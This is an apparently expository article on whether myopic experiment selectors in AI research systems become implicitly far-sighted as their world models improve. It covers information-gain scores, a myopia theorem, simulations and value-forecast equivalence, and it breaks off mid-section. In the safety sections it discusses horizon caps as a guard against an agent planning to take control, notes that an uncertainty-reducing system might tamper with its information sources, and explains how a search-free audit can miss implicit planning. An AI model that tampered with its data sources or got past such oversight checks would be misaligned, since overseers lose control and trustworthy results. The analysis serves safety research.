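# How one-step experiment selection can become far-sighted as its world model improves

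## One-step experiment selection and the idea of capping its horizon

Sequential experimental design is the branch of statistics and machine learning concerned with choosing experiments one at a time, based on the results so far. Examples include a doctor choosing the next blood test and an automated laboratory choosing its next run. The simplest method ranks the available experiments by what each would yield on its own, runs the best one and repeats. Statisticians call this method greedy, or myopic, because it considers only the next result.

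One-step selection can pass over experiments that are useful only later. AI safety researchers have suggested that this limit may also be useful, because a system that cannot plan far ahead has less room for dangerous plans. But a one-step method relies on a model of the world, and a good model may predict later discoveries and the method's own later choices. If those predictions affect how the method ranks experiments, the system could choose as though it had planned ahead, even though its code contains no planning. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from formal results and small simulations, many of them in recent preprints.

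### The selection loop

A one-step selector starts with a belief, which is a probability for each hypothesis it considers. Its world model uses what is already known to predict the probability of each possible result of each candidate experiment. A scoring rule turns these predictions into one score per candidate, and the system runs the experiment with the highest score. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, and rescaling so that the total is one. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out or the answer is certain enough, without ever searching over sequences of experiments.

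*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) describes such selectors as common. It includes among them many designs for "AI co-scientists" and self-driving laboratories, whose scores range from predicted information to a learned rating of plausibility.

The standard score is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a result will bring. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) traces it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. In the notation of *Step-DAD* (2025), where ξ is the experiment, y its result and θ the unknown quantity,

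$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[\,H[p(\theta)]-H[p(\theta\mid\xi,y)]\,\big]$$

H is Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The formula takes the entropy before the experiment, subtracts the entropy after it, and averages over the results the world model predicts.

Take one hypothesis, true or false with equal probability, and a test that is right 60% of the time. (Hassoon and Dredze use a test of this form in their proofs.) Before the test the entropy is 1 bit. Whichever result comes up, the belief moves to 60–40, and the entropy of a 60–40 belief is

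−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits.

The expected gain is therefore small, about 0.029 bits. A system with only this test, repeated with independent errors, would need about 37 runs on average to become 95% sure.

The formula does not specify θ, which may be a yes-or-no answer, a future event, or a hidden cause, meaning an unobserved variable that generates the results and settles the answer. The score's target is the quantity it measures information about. Two selectors with the same beliefs but different targets can rank the same experiments differently.

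A strict one-step score depends only on the cost and predicted result of the next experiment. *PASOA* (2024) describes the greedy rule as picking the next design "as if it was the last one".

### Looking ahead by search

The direct cure for short sight is explicit lookahead, a search over sequences of future experiments and results to a stated depth. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, gives the usual recursive formula for an agent that may stop and answer at any point:

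$$V_0(h)=T(h),\qquad V_d(h)=\max\Big\{T(h),\ \max_j\Big[-c+\sum_o p(o\mid h,j)\,V_{d-1}\big(h\oplus(j,o)\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

Here h is the history of results so far, and T(h) is the average payoff from answering immediately. For each experiment j, the inner part of the formula averages the value of the updated history over the possible results o, then subtracts the experiment's cost c. The value of each updated history comes from the same formula with one fewer step. At depth zero, no experiments remain, so the value is T(h).

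Searching deeper can change whether a test is worth running. Suppose there are three separate tests of the same hypothesis, each right 60% of the time, and each test run subtracts 0.03 from the payoff. Take Sengupta's payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With no test, the best payoff is 0. One test brings an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or 0.17 after the deduction. A second test then seems not worth running. It either agrees with the first and raises confidence, or disagrees and returns the belief to even odds, and the average over both cases is still 0.2, less another 0.03. A search to depth three shows that the second test is worth running, because a third can break a tie. The best plan runs two tests, stops if they agree and runs the third if they don't. It gives the right answer 64.8% of the time and nets about 0.22.

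Selecting tests by information gain would have avoided this mistake. The second test has an information gain of 0.028 bits, almost as much as the first, so a selector that uses its budget only to gain information would still run it. Information gain fails in other situations. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a diagnostic problem in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which other tests would be informative. The test's information gain is zero when calculated one step ahead but positive when calculated two steps ahead, because the longer calculation includes the better test that follows. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) compares a greedy rule with exhaustive search over sequences in four small environments, where the task is to find out which of several candidate models describes the environment.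 The first action carries exactly zero information in all four. Exhaustive search succeeded in all four environments, while the greedy rule succeeded in two.

Deep search takes a lot of computation because each experiment branches into all its possible results, and each result branches into all the remaining experiments. For n experiments with |O| results each, the work grows roughly as (n|O|) to the power of the depth. Thirty experiments with two results each make 60 branches at depth one, 3,600 at depth two, 216,000 at depth three and about 778 million at depth five. Compromises such as rollout take less computation. Rollout tries every first experiment but then follows one fixed rule to the end, which takes about 960 branches for five steps in the same example.

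Deep search also uses the world model at every node, which creates more opportunities for error, and a search that runs out of time can do worse than a shallow one. Sengupta's original depth-three planner fell back on the one-step choice whenever it reached its computing limit before evaluating any candidate at full depth. On one benchmark, this put it 38 percentage points behind a depth-two planner. A corrected version, which completed the depth-two search first and kept that answer as a fallback, never scored below the depth-two planner. The case for one-step selection has always been partly practical, because it takes less computation and its mistakes are easier to trace.

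### Short horizons as a safety measure

A newer argument for capping the horizon concerns safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an AI agent less dangerous. Developers can keep its knowledge narrow, restrict its actions, have a second, trustworthy AI check what it does, or ensure that "it can only plan over a short horizon". The reasoning for a short horizon is that a plan to take control from humanity would presumably be complex and take a long time to carry out, so an agent that cannot plan far ahead could not form one. This argument rests on plausibility and includes no threshold for how short the horizon would have to be.

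The remark concerns agents, but the paper mainly proposes a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI", which is designed to have no goals to pursue. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. The system would still take part in research. It would use its distribution over theories to propose experiments likely to tell them apart, humans would carry out or simulate the experiments, and the new data would go back into the world model.

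Since nobody can list every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues would train a generator that is more likely to propose an experiment the more information it would give about the theories. A second network would estimate that information. To produce training data for this network, the system samples a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory from its current beliefs, then a result that the theory predicts, and computes how much information the result would give. The score therefore measures what an experiment's own result would reveal about the theories themselves.

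That makes it a one-step score in form, but the passage on experiments doesn't cap the horizon or offer short sight as a safeguard. The paper uses other protections against unintended agency, such as a training objective cut off from real-world outcomes and no memory between queries. It does warn that, in experiment design, a system seeking to reduce uncertainty might tamper with the sources of its information.

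Later statements have the same emphasis. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that the central component, the Predictor, is meant to model the world accurately and is never trained to act in it. An overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, which LawZero lists among its research, argues that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block them when necessary. BetaKit reported the project's funding in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, which gives the sum in Canadian dollars.

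Capping the horizon of an experiment selector therefore extends what Bengio and colleagues argue by combining their remark about agents with their one-step account of experiments. The extension is natural because a selector that credits an action only with its next result gives no credit for gathering resources or access that would be useful ten steps later. The cap also looks easy to audit, because an engineer can read the code and confirm that it contains no search.

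The safety argument requires the system's choices to be short-sighted, and the absence of search doesn't guarantee that. Bengio and colleagues themselves distinguish explicit planning, as in a chess program that searches a tree of moves, from planning that is implicit in learned behaviour, as in a neural network that proposes a chess move instantly. In experiment design, *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* describes neural networks that map the results so far straight to the next experiment and are trained to maximize the information from the whole sequence. An inspector who looked only for a search routine would pass such a network, although its developers had trained it to take the long-term effects of its choices into account.

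### What counts as implicit far-sightedness

Those networks are far-sighted on purpose. The harder case is a selector that scores candidates one at a time, as the cap requires, and still ends up with far-sighted choices because of what its world model has learned to predict. Such a selector shows implicit far-sightedness when two conditions hold:

1. Its choice differs from the one that the strict one-step score would give.
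2. The choice changes when only the predictions about later steps change, while the costs and the predicted results of all the experiments available now stay the same.

A planner with explicit lookahead can meet both conditions too, which is why the definition covers only selectors that do no search.

Random noise meets only the first condition. Suppose a selector can run either the 60% test, worth 0.029 bits, or a test that is right 55% of the time, worth 0.007 bits, at the same cost. The strict score always picks the 60% test. A selector that samples in proportion to information gain, one simple version of the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose, will pick the 55% test about one time in five. This departs from the strict score, but it doesn't depend on forecasts about later steps, so changing those forecasts leaves the odds at about four to one. The comparison uses odds because a random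 selector's choice on a single draw may change by chance. Hassoon and Dredze also treat undirected exploration separately from the short-sighted rules in their main theorem.

Good results don't prove foresight either. In a maze in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, all the first moves tied under the greedy rule, so the order in which the program listed the actions determined which one it took. Depending on that order, the rule either took the right move and scored 1 or took the wrong one and scored 0.

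The following case meets both conditions. A selector can run the 60% test or, for the same cost, build an instrument. Building the instrument reveals nothing itself but allows a gated experiment, one that is unavailable until the instrument exists. The strict score is 0.029 bits for the test and zero for the instrument, so a selector using that score alone runs the test. Suppose the selector adds to each option's score a single number from its world model, the amount of information that usually follows once somebody has taken that option. If the number is 0.2 bits for the test and 0.9 for the instrument, the totals are 0.229 and 0.9, and the selector builds the instrument. If the forecast for the instrument falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the selector runs the test again. In both cases it chooses without comparing sequences of experiments.

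Hassoon and Dredze's theorem about short-sighted selection does not rule out selectors like this, because it does not cover every learned score. They note that a score from a language model, for instance, may encode a preference for acquiring capabilities that become useful later. They offer this as a limit on their proof, not as behavior observed in a system.

Three kinds of prediction might produce the effect. A world model may have learned to forecast the discoveries an experiment tends to lead to, as in the instrument example. It may contain a self-model that predicts the selector's later choices, so that an experiment's score reflects what the selector will do with the result. Or it may have learned which information will be useful, for instance by representing a hidden cause that shows where to look next, so an experiment can score well for what it reveals about that cause. This last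 kind of score is still one-step in form, and whether it differs from a strict one-step score depends on which target the comparison uses.

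## What a strict one-step score cannot see, however good the model

A more accurate world model improves every prediction a selector could use, but a strict one-step score depends only on those about the next experiment. An experiment that is certain to reveal nothing itself therefore scores zero however good the model is, even when it is the first step on the most efficient route to the answer. This is the main reason to doubt that better prediction alone lengthens a selector's horizon, and it is clearest in gated experiments.

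### Thirty-seven tests against three steps

Hassoon and Dredze base their proofs on a family of small problems. In one that is easy to work through by hand, a hypothesis is true or false with equal probability, and the goal is to be 95% sure which. A direct test costs 1 and is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. An exact test also costs 1 and is always right, but it needs an instrument that takes two builds, one after the other. Each build costs 1, always succeeds and reveals nothing about the hypothesis.

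With direct tests alone, the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of results for one answer minus the number for the other. Each extra result in the lead multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A lead of seven falls just short, at 17.1 to 1 (94.5%), so it takes a lead of eight, which gives 25.6 to 1 (96.2%).

Reaching a lead of eight takes many tests because each test moves the lead towards the right answer by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. When testing stops, the right answer is eight ahead with probability 0.962 and eight behind with probability 0.038, so its average lead is 7.4. Testing therefore takes 7.4 / 0.2 = 37 tests on average. Two builds and the exact test take three steps in all and identify the right answer with certainty.

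A selector with the strict score never builds. The direct test initially scores 0.029 bits per unit of cost, while the first build scores zero. The direct test gives less information as confidence grows, falling to about 0.006 bits at a lead of seven, but its score never reaches zero. The selector therefore keeps testing until it reaches the goal, at about 12 times the necessary cost.

A better rule for when to stop testing would save little. Hassoon and Dredze use a standard lower bound on the average number of tests N:

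$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \ge\ \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{\gamma\,\ln\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here ε is the permitted error rate, 0.05, and γ is the test's edge over guessing, so the test is right with probability (1 + γ)/2. For the 60% test, γ is 0.2 and the bound is about 33 tests. When γ is small, the denominator is roughly proportional to γ², so halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of direct tests needed, while the work of building stays the same.

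| Direct test is right | Lead needed | Direct tests, on average | Cost of building and testing exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 8 | 37 | 3 |
| 55% of the time | 15 | 136 | 3 |
| 51% of the time | 74 | about 3,300 | 3 |

### Why a perfect model makes no difference

Hassoon and Dredze prove their result for a whole class of selectors, which includes those that look a fixed number of steps ahead. A selector with horizon d belongs to the class if it always picks an action a that maximizes

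$$F_s\big(c(a),\,O^{\le d}_{s,a}\big)$$

where s is the current state, c(a) is the cost of the action and O is the joint distribution of all the results that could arrive within d steps of choosing it. The score F must meet three conditions. It depends on the action only through c and O. At equal cost, it never ranks a noisier version of the same results higher. And it always ranks an action that brings some information about the target above one that brings none, whatever the two cost. Expected information gain per unit of cost meets all three.

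The central lemma compares the first build with an imaginary action that costs the same and does nothing. If the exact test lies beyond the horizon, both actions lead to the same results within the horizon, so any score in the class must rate them equally. The direct test gives some information, so it scores higher than both. Running it doesn't bring the instrument any closer, so the selector faces the same comparison at the next choice and never takes the first build.

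The horizon in this argument counts every action as a step, including the exact test. In the running example the exact result arrives at step three, so a horizon of two is too short even though there are only two builds. Within two steps, the builds give no information, while two direct tests give 0.057 bits. Within three steps, the builds and the exact test give a full bit, while three direct tests using the same resources give 0.084 bits. A selector with a horizon of two never makes the first build itself, but it would finish the instrument if somebody else had made that build, because the exact result would then be two steps away.

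A one-step score is short-sighted here even with a perfect world model. Such a model would give the correct probability for every result of every sequence of experiments, and would include the fact that two builds unlock an exact test. It would still correctly predict that the first build reveals nothing about the hypothesis, and the one-step score uses only that prediction and the build's cost. A worse model might help by accident, because if it wrongly predicted 0.05 bits from the first build, the selector would choose the build over the direct test. Correcting the error would return the selector to direct tests, so in this problem a more accurate model makes the short-sighted choice more reliable.

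Hassoon and Dredze derive a theorem of unbounded loss from the lemma. For any fixed horizon and any factor, there is a problem on which every selector in the class incurs at least that many times the lowest possible cost. They construct the problem by making the chain of builds longer than the horizon and then weakening the direct test until the loss reaches the required factor. Any single problem in the family can still be solved with a long enough horizon, but no fixed horizon is long enough for all of them.

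In a variant of the problem, the selector never reaches the goal. A hidden fault, present with probability 10%, reverses the direct test throughout the problem. Repeated testing shows which answer the test favours but not whether the fault is present, so confidence can never rise above 90%. As further direct tests stop adding information, their score sinks towards zero, so the result also assumes that the selector doesn't choose a build to break a tie.

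The third condition on the score excludes some strict one-step scores. For instance, a score that subtracts cost from information might rank building an instrument at almost no cost above running a weak test that costs 1. But it would rank spending the same small amount on nothing just as high. The score would favor building only because of the low cost, and the model's knowledge of what the instrument can do would not affect the choice.

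Hassoon and Dredze limit their claims. They describe the theorem as a clarifying lower bound whose proof is direct once the class is defined. They assume that builds reveal nothing about the answer, and say that actions that both build and inform would need a new analysis. They designed the problems to defeat short-sighted selectors, and they offer no evidence that real research often involves long chains of prerequisites. The work is a single preprint from August 2026, without independent replication. This matters mainly for the simulations, since a reader can check the lemma line by line.

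### What happened in simulation

Hassoon and Dredze compared one-step information gain with their own planner, CG-Plan, in simulations that used a hidden circuit of logic elements. Low-cost tests at the outer nodes picked up a weak signal from an inner node, and measuring the inner node directly required tools that had to come in a fixed order. All the selectors shared the same beliefs and predictions and differed only in their rule for choosing. CG-Plan adds to the cost of each action an estimate of the remaining cost of reaching the goal, including the cost of any missing tools.

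The main experiment had a budget of 30 and two tools that cost 3 each to build. CG-Plan reached the goal and gave the right answer in all 100 simulated worlds, at an average cost of 9.2. It spent 6 of this on the two tools and the rest on about three tests. One-step information gain built neither tool, spent its whole budget on weak tests, and did not reach the goal in any of the 100 worlds.

The gap depended on how much the cheap tests revealed. One-step information gain always failed at a signal strength of 0.02 or below. Its success rate rose to 12% at 0.03, 41% at 0.04, 84% at 0.06 and 100% from 0.08 upwards. The intermediate rates are imprecise because the program estimated information gain by random sampling and the candidates' scores were nearly tied. With fewer samples, the success rate at 0.03 fell from 12% to 3%.

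With a longer horizon, the selector could handle longer chains of builds, but it still failed when a chain was too long. Across chains of one to four builds and horizons of one to five, it succeeded exactly when its horizon was greater than the number of builds. This agrees with the lemma but adds little independent support, because the program used a shortcut that chose to build only when the decisive measurement was within the horizon.

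Random exploration could help, but it was very inefficient. Hassoon and Dredze tested a selector that chose at random one time in ten, with a budget of 300. When the cheap tests were weak but usable, it always reached the goal, at 11 to 19 times CG-Plan's cost. When the tests were nearly useless, it failed in all 30 runs. With 64 irrelevant tools available, it completed 24 builds on average, most of them irrelevant.

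The most useful comparison for foresight is between two versions of CG-Plan. The full version reached the goal in all 20 worlds. A version without the estimate of missing tools built nothing and failed in all 20. Both used the same world model and chose one action at a time, picking the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated remaining cost. In the running example, the first build scores 1 + 2 = 3. A direct test scores 1 + 3 = 4, because after a single weak result the lowest-cost way to finish is still to build. The selector therefore builds without comparing sequences of experiments when it chooses.

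The foresight in CG-Plan comes from the extra number in its score. Hassoon and Dredze built that number in by giving the planner a complete map of which tools unlock which measurements and a formula for the cost of the missing ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that such a number would arise from prediction alone.

### When one step is already enough

In many problems the one-step choice is also the best long-term choice, or close to it. For example, a component might fail above an unknown threshold voltage that has 1,024 equally likely values. A test at any voltage shows without error whether the component fails there. The test with the highest information gain splits the remaining possibilities in half, so ten such tests find the threshold. No plan could use fewer tests on average, because a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit and identifying the threshold requires ten bits.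 The sequence looks planned even though the selector chose each test only for its own result.

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, gave a general condition under which one-step choice works well. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected benefit of experiment e after the results ψ. The condition is that

$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(e\mid\psi')$$

whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more. In words, the expected benefit of an experiment never grows as other results come in, so waiting never makes it more useful. If the expected benefit is also never negative, the one-step rule obtains on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive plan would obtain with the same number of experiments. Ruling out hypotheses with error-free tests, as in the voltage example, meets the condition if the benefit is the total prior probability of the hypotheses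 eliminated.

Guarantees on the cost of reaching a fixed goal have been harder to establish. Golovin and Krause's first proof contained an error, and *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample to the corrected bound. The counterexample has four experiments. Three look equally good at the start, and the one-step rule may begin with the one that overlaps with the other two, making each of them less useful. The rule's average cost is then about 2.88, compared with 2.50 for the best plan. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) gives a bound that still stands. If progress comes in whole units and the goal is Q units, the one-step rule costs at most 4(1 + ln Q) times the optimum.

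The running example falls outside these guarantees for two reasons. Golovin and Krause assume that every experiment is available from the start, but the exact test isn't. The benefit of each step also rises along the route, from nothing for each build to a full bit for the exact test. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Golovin and Krause prove that no fast algorithm can come close to the best result on every problem without their condition, whether it uses search or a one-step rule. Fast selectors that do well on gated problems must therefore be relying on regularities in those particular problems.

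*Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2018) reached a stronger conclusion for a narrower setting. A decision-maker wants to learn one unknown quantity, the target, from several sources, such as news outlets with related biases. Each reading is a weighted sum of unknown quantities plus normally distributed noise. The decision-maker takes a fixed number of readings per period, and the one-step rule picks those that will leave the least uncertainty about the target at the end of the period.

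Liang and colleagues prove that the one-step rule is optimal from the start if each period allows enough readings. The same holds for any number of readings if a reading from one source never changes the relative value of the others. In almost all remaining cases, the best plan follows the rule after a finite number of periods.

The one-step rule goes wrong here when sources complement each other, so that two readings are worth much more together than apart. For example, one source might report the target plus a bias, and another the bias alone. As readings accumulate, the decision-maker's uncertainties about the different sources become nearly independent and the complementarity fades. The best long-term plan then comes to match the one-step choice, though the one-step rule is still just as short-sighted. A selector whose results improve as it learns may be benefiting from the same process.

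These results assume that the decision-maker needs every source to estimate the target. If some sources are redundant, a selector that always follows the one-step rule can do permanently worse. Liang and colleagues give an example with three sources, each with independent noise of variance 1. The first reports half the target, the second reports the target plus a bias, and the third reports the target minus the same bias. If the variance of the bias is above 3, the first source always gives the best single reading, and because it provides no information about the bias, the one-step rule uses it forever. A patient decision-maker eventually alternates between the other two, because averaging them cancels the bias. Each reading from the pair then adds 1 to precision, the inverse of variance, while each reading from the first source adds 0.25, so the patient decision-maker learns four times as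 fast. The one-step rule falls behind even though the world model is exactly right and all three sources are available from the start.

Good results over a long sequence are therefore weak evidence of lookahead. In the voltage example, a selector using the strict score and a planner with unlimited depth would make equally good choices. A test can distinguish them only if the experiment with the best strict score is not the best one for the long term.

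### Scores outside the proof

Whether a selector belongs to Hassoon and Dredze's class depends only on its scoring rule. If a laboratory used a highly capable language model to propose experiments, and the last step picked the proposal with the most expected information, the selector would still belong to the class. The lemma would apply in full, however well the language model represented each instrument's purpose.

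A learned score, or a rating directly from a language model, is not necessarily an information score with a bounded horizon, and Hassoon and Dredze apply their theorem to such scores only to the extent that they approximate one. They consider it an empirical question whether models that rate experiments rate them higher for acquiring new tools. They suggest a simple test that works on any selector without inspecting its internals, which is to count how many builds it completes before it reaches an answer.

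In the running example, perfect knowledge of the instrument does not change the choice when the score uses only the next result, but adding a forecast of the remaining cost to the score does. Whether a better world model can make a one-step selector far-sighted therefore depends on which of the model's predictions the score is allowed to use.

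## Scoring experiments by the discoveries they are predicted to lead to

A world model can predict not only the next result but also the value-to-go, which is the total gain or loss from everything that follows a choice. If that prediction is accurate, a selector that includes it in each candidate's score makes the same choices as a planner that searches to the end, even though the selector compares only the actions available now.

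### Why one number can replace a search

Let J(s) be the lowest average cost of reaching the goal from state s, where the state includes the current belief and the tools already built. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates this cost to the costs of the states that can come next:

$$J(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]$$

Here c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that doing so leads to state s′. The equation holds because the rest of a best plan must itself be a best plan from the state the first action leads to. Otherwise, switching to a lower-cost plan from that state would reduce the total cost.

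The quantity in brackets, usually written Q(s,a), is the total cost of taking action a and then acting as well as possible. Every best plan starts with an action that has the lowest Q. The same is true in the new state after each result, so a selector that always picks an action with the lowest Q follows a best plan throughout.

The formula for explicit lookahead has the same structure, but a search-based planner must compute each next state's value by branching into the states after it. A selector with a stored forecast looks only one step ahead, however distant the payoff, because training the forecast has already replaced the search.

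The scores in the running example are values of Q. The first build was the better choice because its score was 3, lower than the 4 for a direct test. At the next choice, the scores are 2 for the second build and 3 for a direct test. At the choice after that, they are 1 for the exact test and 2 for a direct test.

A selector with an accurate forecast doesn't build in every state. Suppose direct tests have already produced a lead of seven. One more result in the same direction would be enough, and the chance of getting it is about 59%. Testing once, and building only if the result disagrees, takes 1 + 0.41 × 3 ≈ 2.2 steps on average, so the selector runs the test. It would build at a lead of six.

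This selector is implicitly far-sighted in the sense defined at the start. It picks the first build, whereas the strict one-step score picks the direct test. Its choice can also change when only the predictions about later steps change. If the model predicted that the second build would cost 50 instead of 1, the experiments available now would be the same, but the building route would cost 52 and the selector would test directly, at an average cost of 37.

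### Turning a one-step score into a long-term reward

The equivalence also works in reverse. Let M(s,a) be any one-step score, such as a supervisor's approval of action a in state s, with higher scores being better. Then M is also the optimal value function of a long-term planner that receives the reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To check this, add the best discounted score in the next state, γ max M(s′,a′), to the reward. The two terms cancel and leave M(s,a), as the Bellman equation requires.

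Even the strict information score passes this check. In the running example, the score is 0.029 for a direct test and 0 for the first build. With γ = 0.9, the matching reward is about 0.004 for the first direct test and −0.026 for the first build. A planner with unlimited foresight that maximized this reward would never build, because the reward penalizes building.

The conversion needs a reward that can depend on the action as well as on the state it leads to. Suppose a supervisor approves of building an instrument with permission but disapproves of building it without permission. If both actions lead to the same state, a reward that depends only on states is the same for both, so it can't reproduce the supervisor's scores.

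The conversion also applies to arbitrary scores. If a program assigned every action a random number and always took the action with the highest number, some reward would make its choices optimal too. The existence of a matching reward therefore doesn't show whether a selector is far-sighted. The relevant test is whether its choices respond to predictions about later steps. The information score fails this test because changing those predictions changes the matching reward but not the choice.

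If supervisors approve of an action because they expect it to lead to a discovery, their approval score already includes that forecast. A system that learns to predict the score therefore has to learn something about long-term consequences. Whether training on one-step approval is still safer than training on long-term rewards is a separate dispute.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

A selector can make far-sighted choices with an imperfect forecast. The totals in the running example are 3 for building and 4 for testing. If each forecast is wrong by less than half a unit, the total for building stays below 3.5 and the total for testing stays above it. The totals differ by one unit at every step of the route, so a selector with errors of this size completes the instrument. Errors that affect both totals equally don't matter, because the choice depends only on the difference between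 them.

The margin stays at one unit as the chain gets longer. With 20 builds, the totals are 21 and 22, so the permitted error of half a unit is about 2% of the total, compared with 17% in the original example. The forecast therefore needs a smaller percentage error to guarantee the right choice.

More candidates also make the problem harder, because one of them is more likely to look much better than it is. Suppose the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a unit. When the only options are the first build and the direct test, the selector picks the build 92% of the time. Now add 20 useless tools, where building one lowers the total by 1, to a true value of 4. The selector then picks the first build only about 54% of the time.

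Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give a general limit on the damage that forecast errors can do, slightly tightening a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas. If the forecast for every state is within ε of its true value, then a selector that always takes the action with the best forecast loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

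compared with the best plan. If the forecast is for the total value of each action, as with Q, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ).

The proof starts from the state where the selector's loss, L, is largest. There, the selector takes an action that looks at least as good as the best one. Each forecast is wrong by at most ε, so this choice would lose at most 2γε if the selector acted perfectly afterwards. The selector may go on making mistakes, but its loss from the next state onwards is at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the formula above.

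An online chapter, *Upper bounds on policy loss*, states the same limit for costs and calls it quite likely loose. It probably is loose for most patterns of error, since errors in different states rarely all lead to the same mistake. But a version of the running example reaches the limit. This version uses the variant in which a hidden fault prevents direct tests from ever giving 95% confidence, and discounts costs by 0.9 per step. Building first costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and testing once first costs 3.44, a difference of 0.73.

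If all errors are below 0.36, the selector builds and loses nothing. If they are slightly larger, the forecast can overestimate the cost of building and underestimate the cost of testing in every state. The selector then tests forever at a total discounted cost of 10, which is 7.29 more than necessary and equal to the limit. In this example, foresight therefore appears abruptly as the forecast improves, because the error either reverses the choice or has no effect.

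The selector's horizon grows more gradually. For a chain of n builds in the same variant, the difference between building first and testing first is γⁿ⁺¹, so the selector is sure to build first if the errors are below half of that. With γ = 0.9, each halving of the error adds six or seven builds to the longest chain that the selector is sure to start.

Singh and Yee's limit requires γ to be below 1 and becomes very weak as γ approaches 1. Calculating ε requires the true values, but a developer can bound it by comparing each forecast with the one the Bellman equation gives from the forecasts for the next states. A selector can also have a small loss and still never reach the goal. With γ = 0.5 in the variant above, the total penalty is 1.75 for building and 2 for never finishing, so a selector that never finishes loses only 0.25. Singh and Yee also say that there were few guarantees that learning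 would produce a good forecast.

### Better prediction of the next step may not help

Choosing well depends on predicting the value-to-go accurately, and a model can improve in other ways without improving that prediction. In the running example, suppose a model overestimates the direct test's accuracy at 62%, and so predicts that direct testing will take about 27 tests instead of 37. Correcting this error improves its prediction of the next result but doesn't change the choice, because two builds and an exact test take only 3 steps, far fewer than either number. Learning that two builds unlock an exact test does change the choice, although it doesn't improve the prediction of the next result.

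Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a larger gap between the two kinds of accuracy. The paper independently reproduces LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict a compressed description of the next camera image. In the test environment, an agent has to reach a goal position in an arena with two rooms and one door. Singh compared three trained models on the same 50 episodes per task. Near goals were positions the agent had reached 25 frames later in a recorded run, and far goals were positions it had reached 100 frames later.

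| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The one-step error is measured relative to a prediction that nothing moves, so a model with an error of 1 is no better than that prediction. On near goals, success rises as the error falls. On far goals, the least accurate model does best by a wide margin. With 50 steps allowed, the agent using that model ended an average of 41 units from the goal. With the two more accurate models, it ended 117 and 123 units away, farther than an agent acting at random, which ended 111 units away.

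All three models were used in a planner that searches explicitly, so the experiment doesn't test a one-step selector. The planner sampled sequences of five blocks of five steps, refined the best ones, and scored each by how close its predicted end state was to the goal. For a far goal, the planner had to use that distance to estimate the value of everything beyond the plan. A better one-step model predicts the end state more accurately, but it doesn't necessarily make the distance a better estimate of that value. This could explain why the improvement didn't carry over. Singh instead suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to choose more extreme actions and overshoot, but tested neither explanation.

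The result is also fragile. The early reproduction took one frame as input while the other two models took three, which may account for the difference. Singh trained each configuration only once. A planned, carefully matched comparison elsewhere in the same paper found a 39-point effect on one model and no detectable effect on another. The far goals were also unusual because they all came from recorded runs that lasted until the time limit. The three models are enough to show that a model with low one-step error can still make poor long-range choices, but not how often this happens.

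### What ratings of research learn to predict

Several groups have trained language models on the outcomes of past research to rate research ideas. Whether such a rating could make a selector far-sighted depends on the training label. If the label records only how an idea performed in its own evaluation, the model learns to predict the immediate result, but it may learn something close to a value-to-go if the label also covers what happened afterwards.

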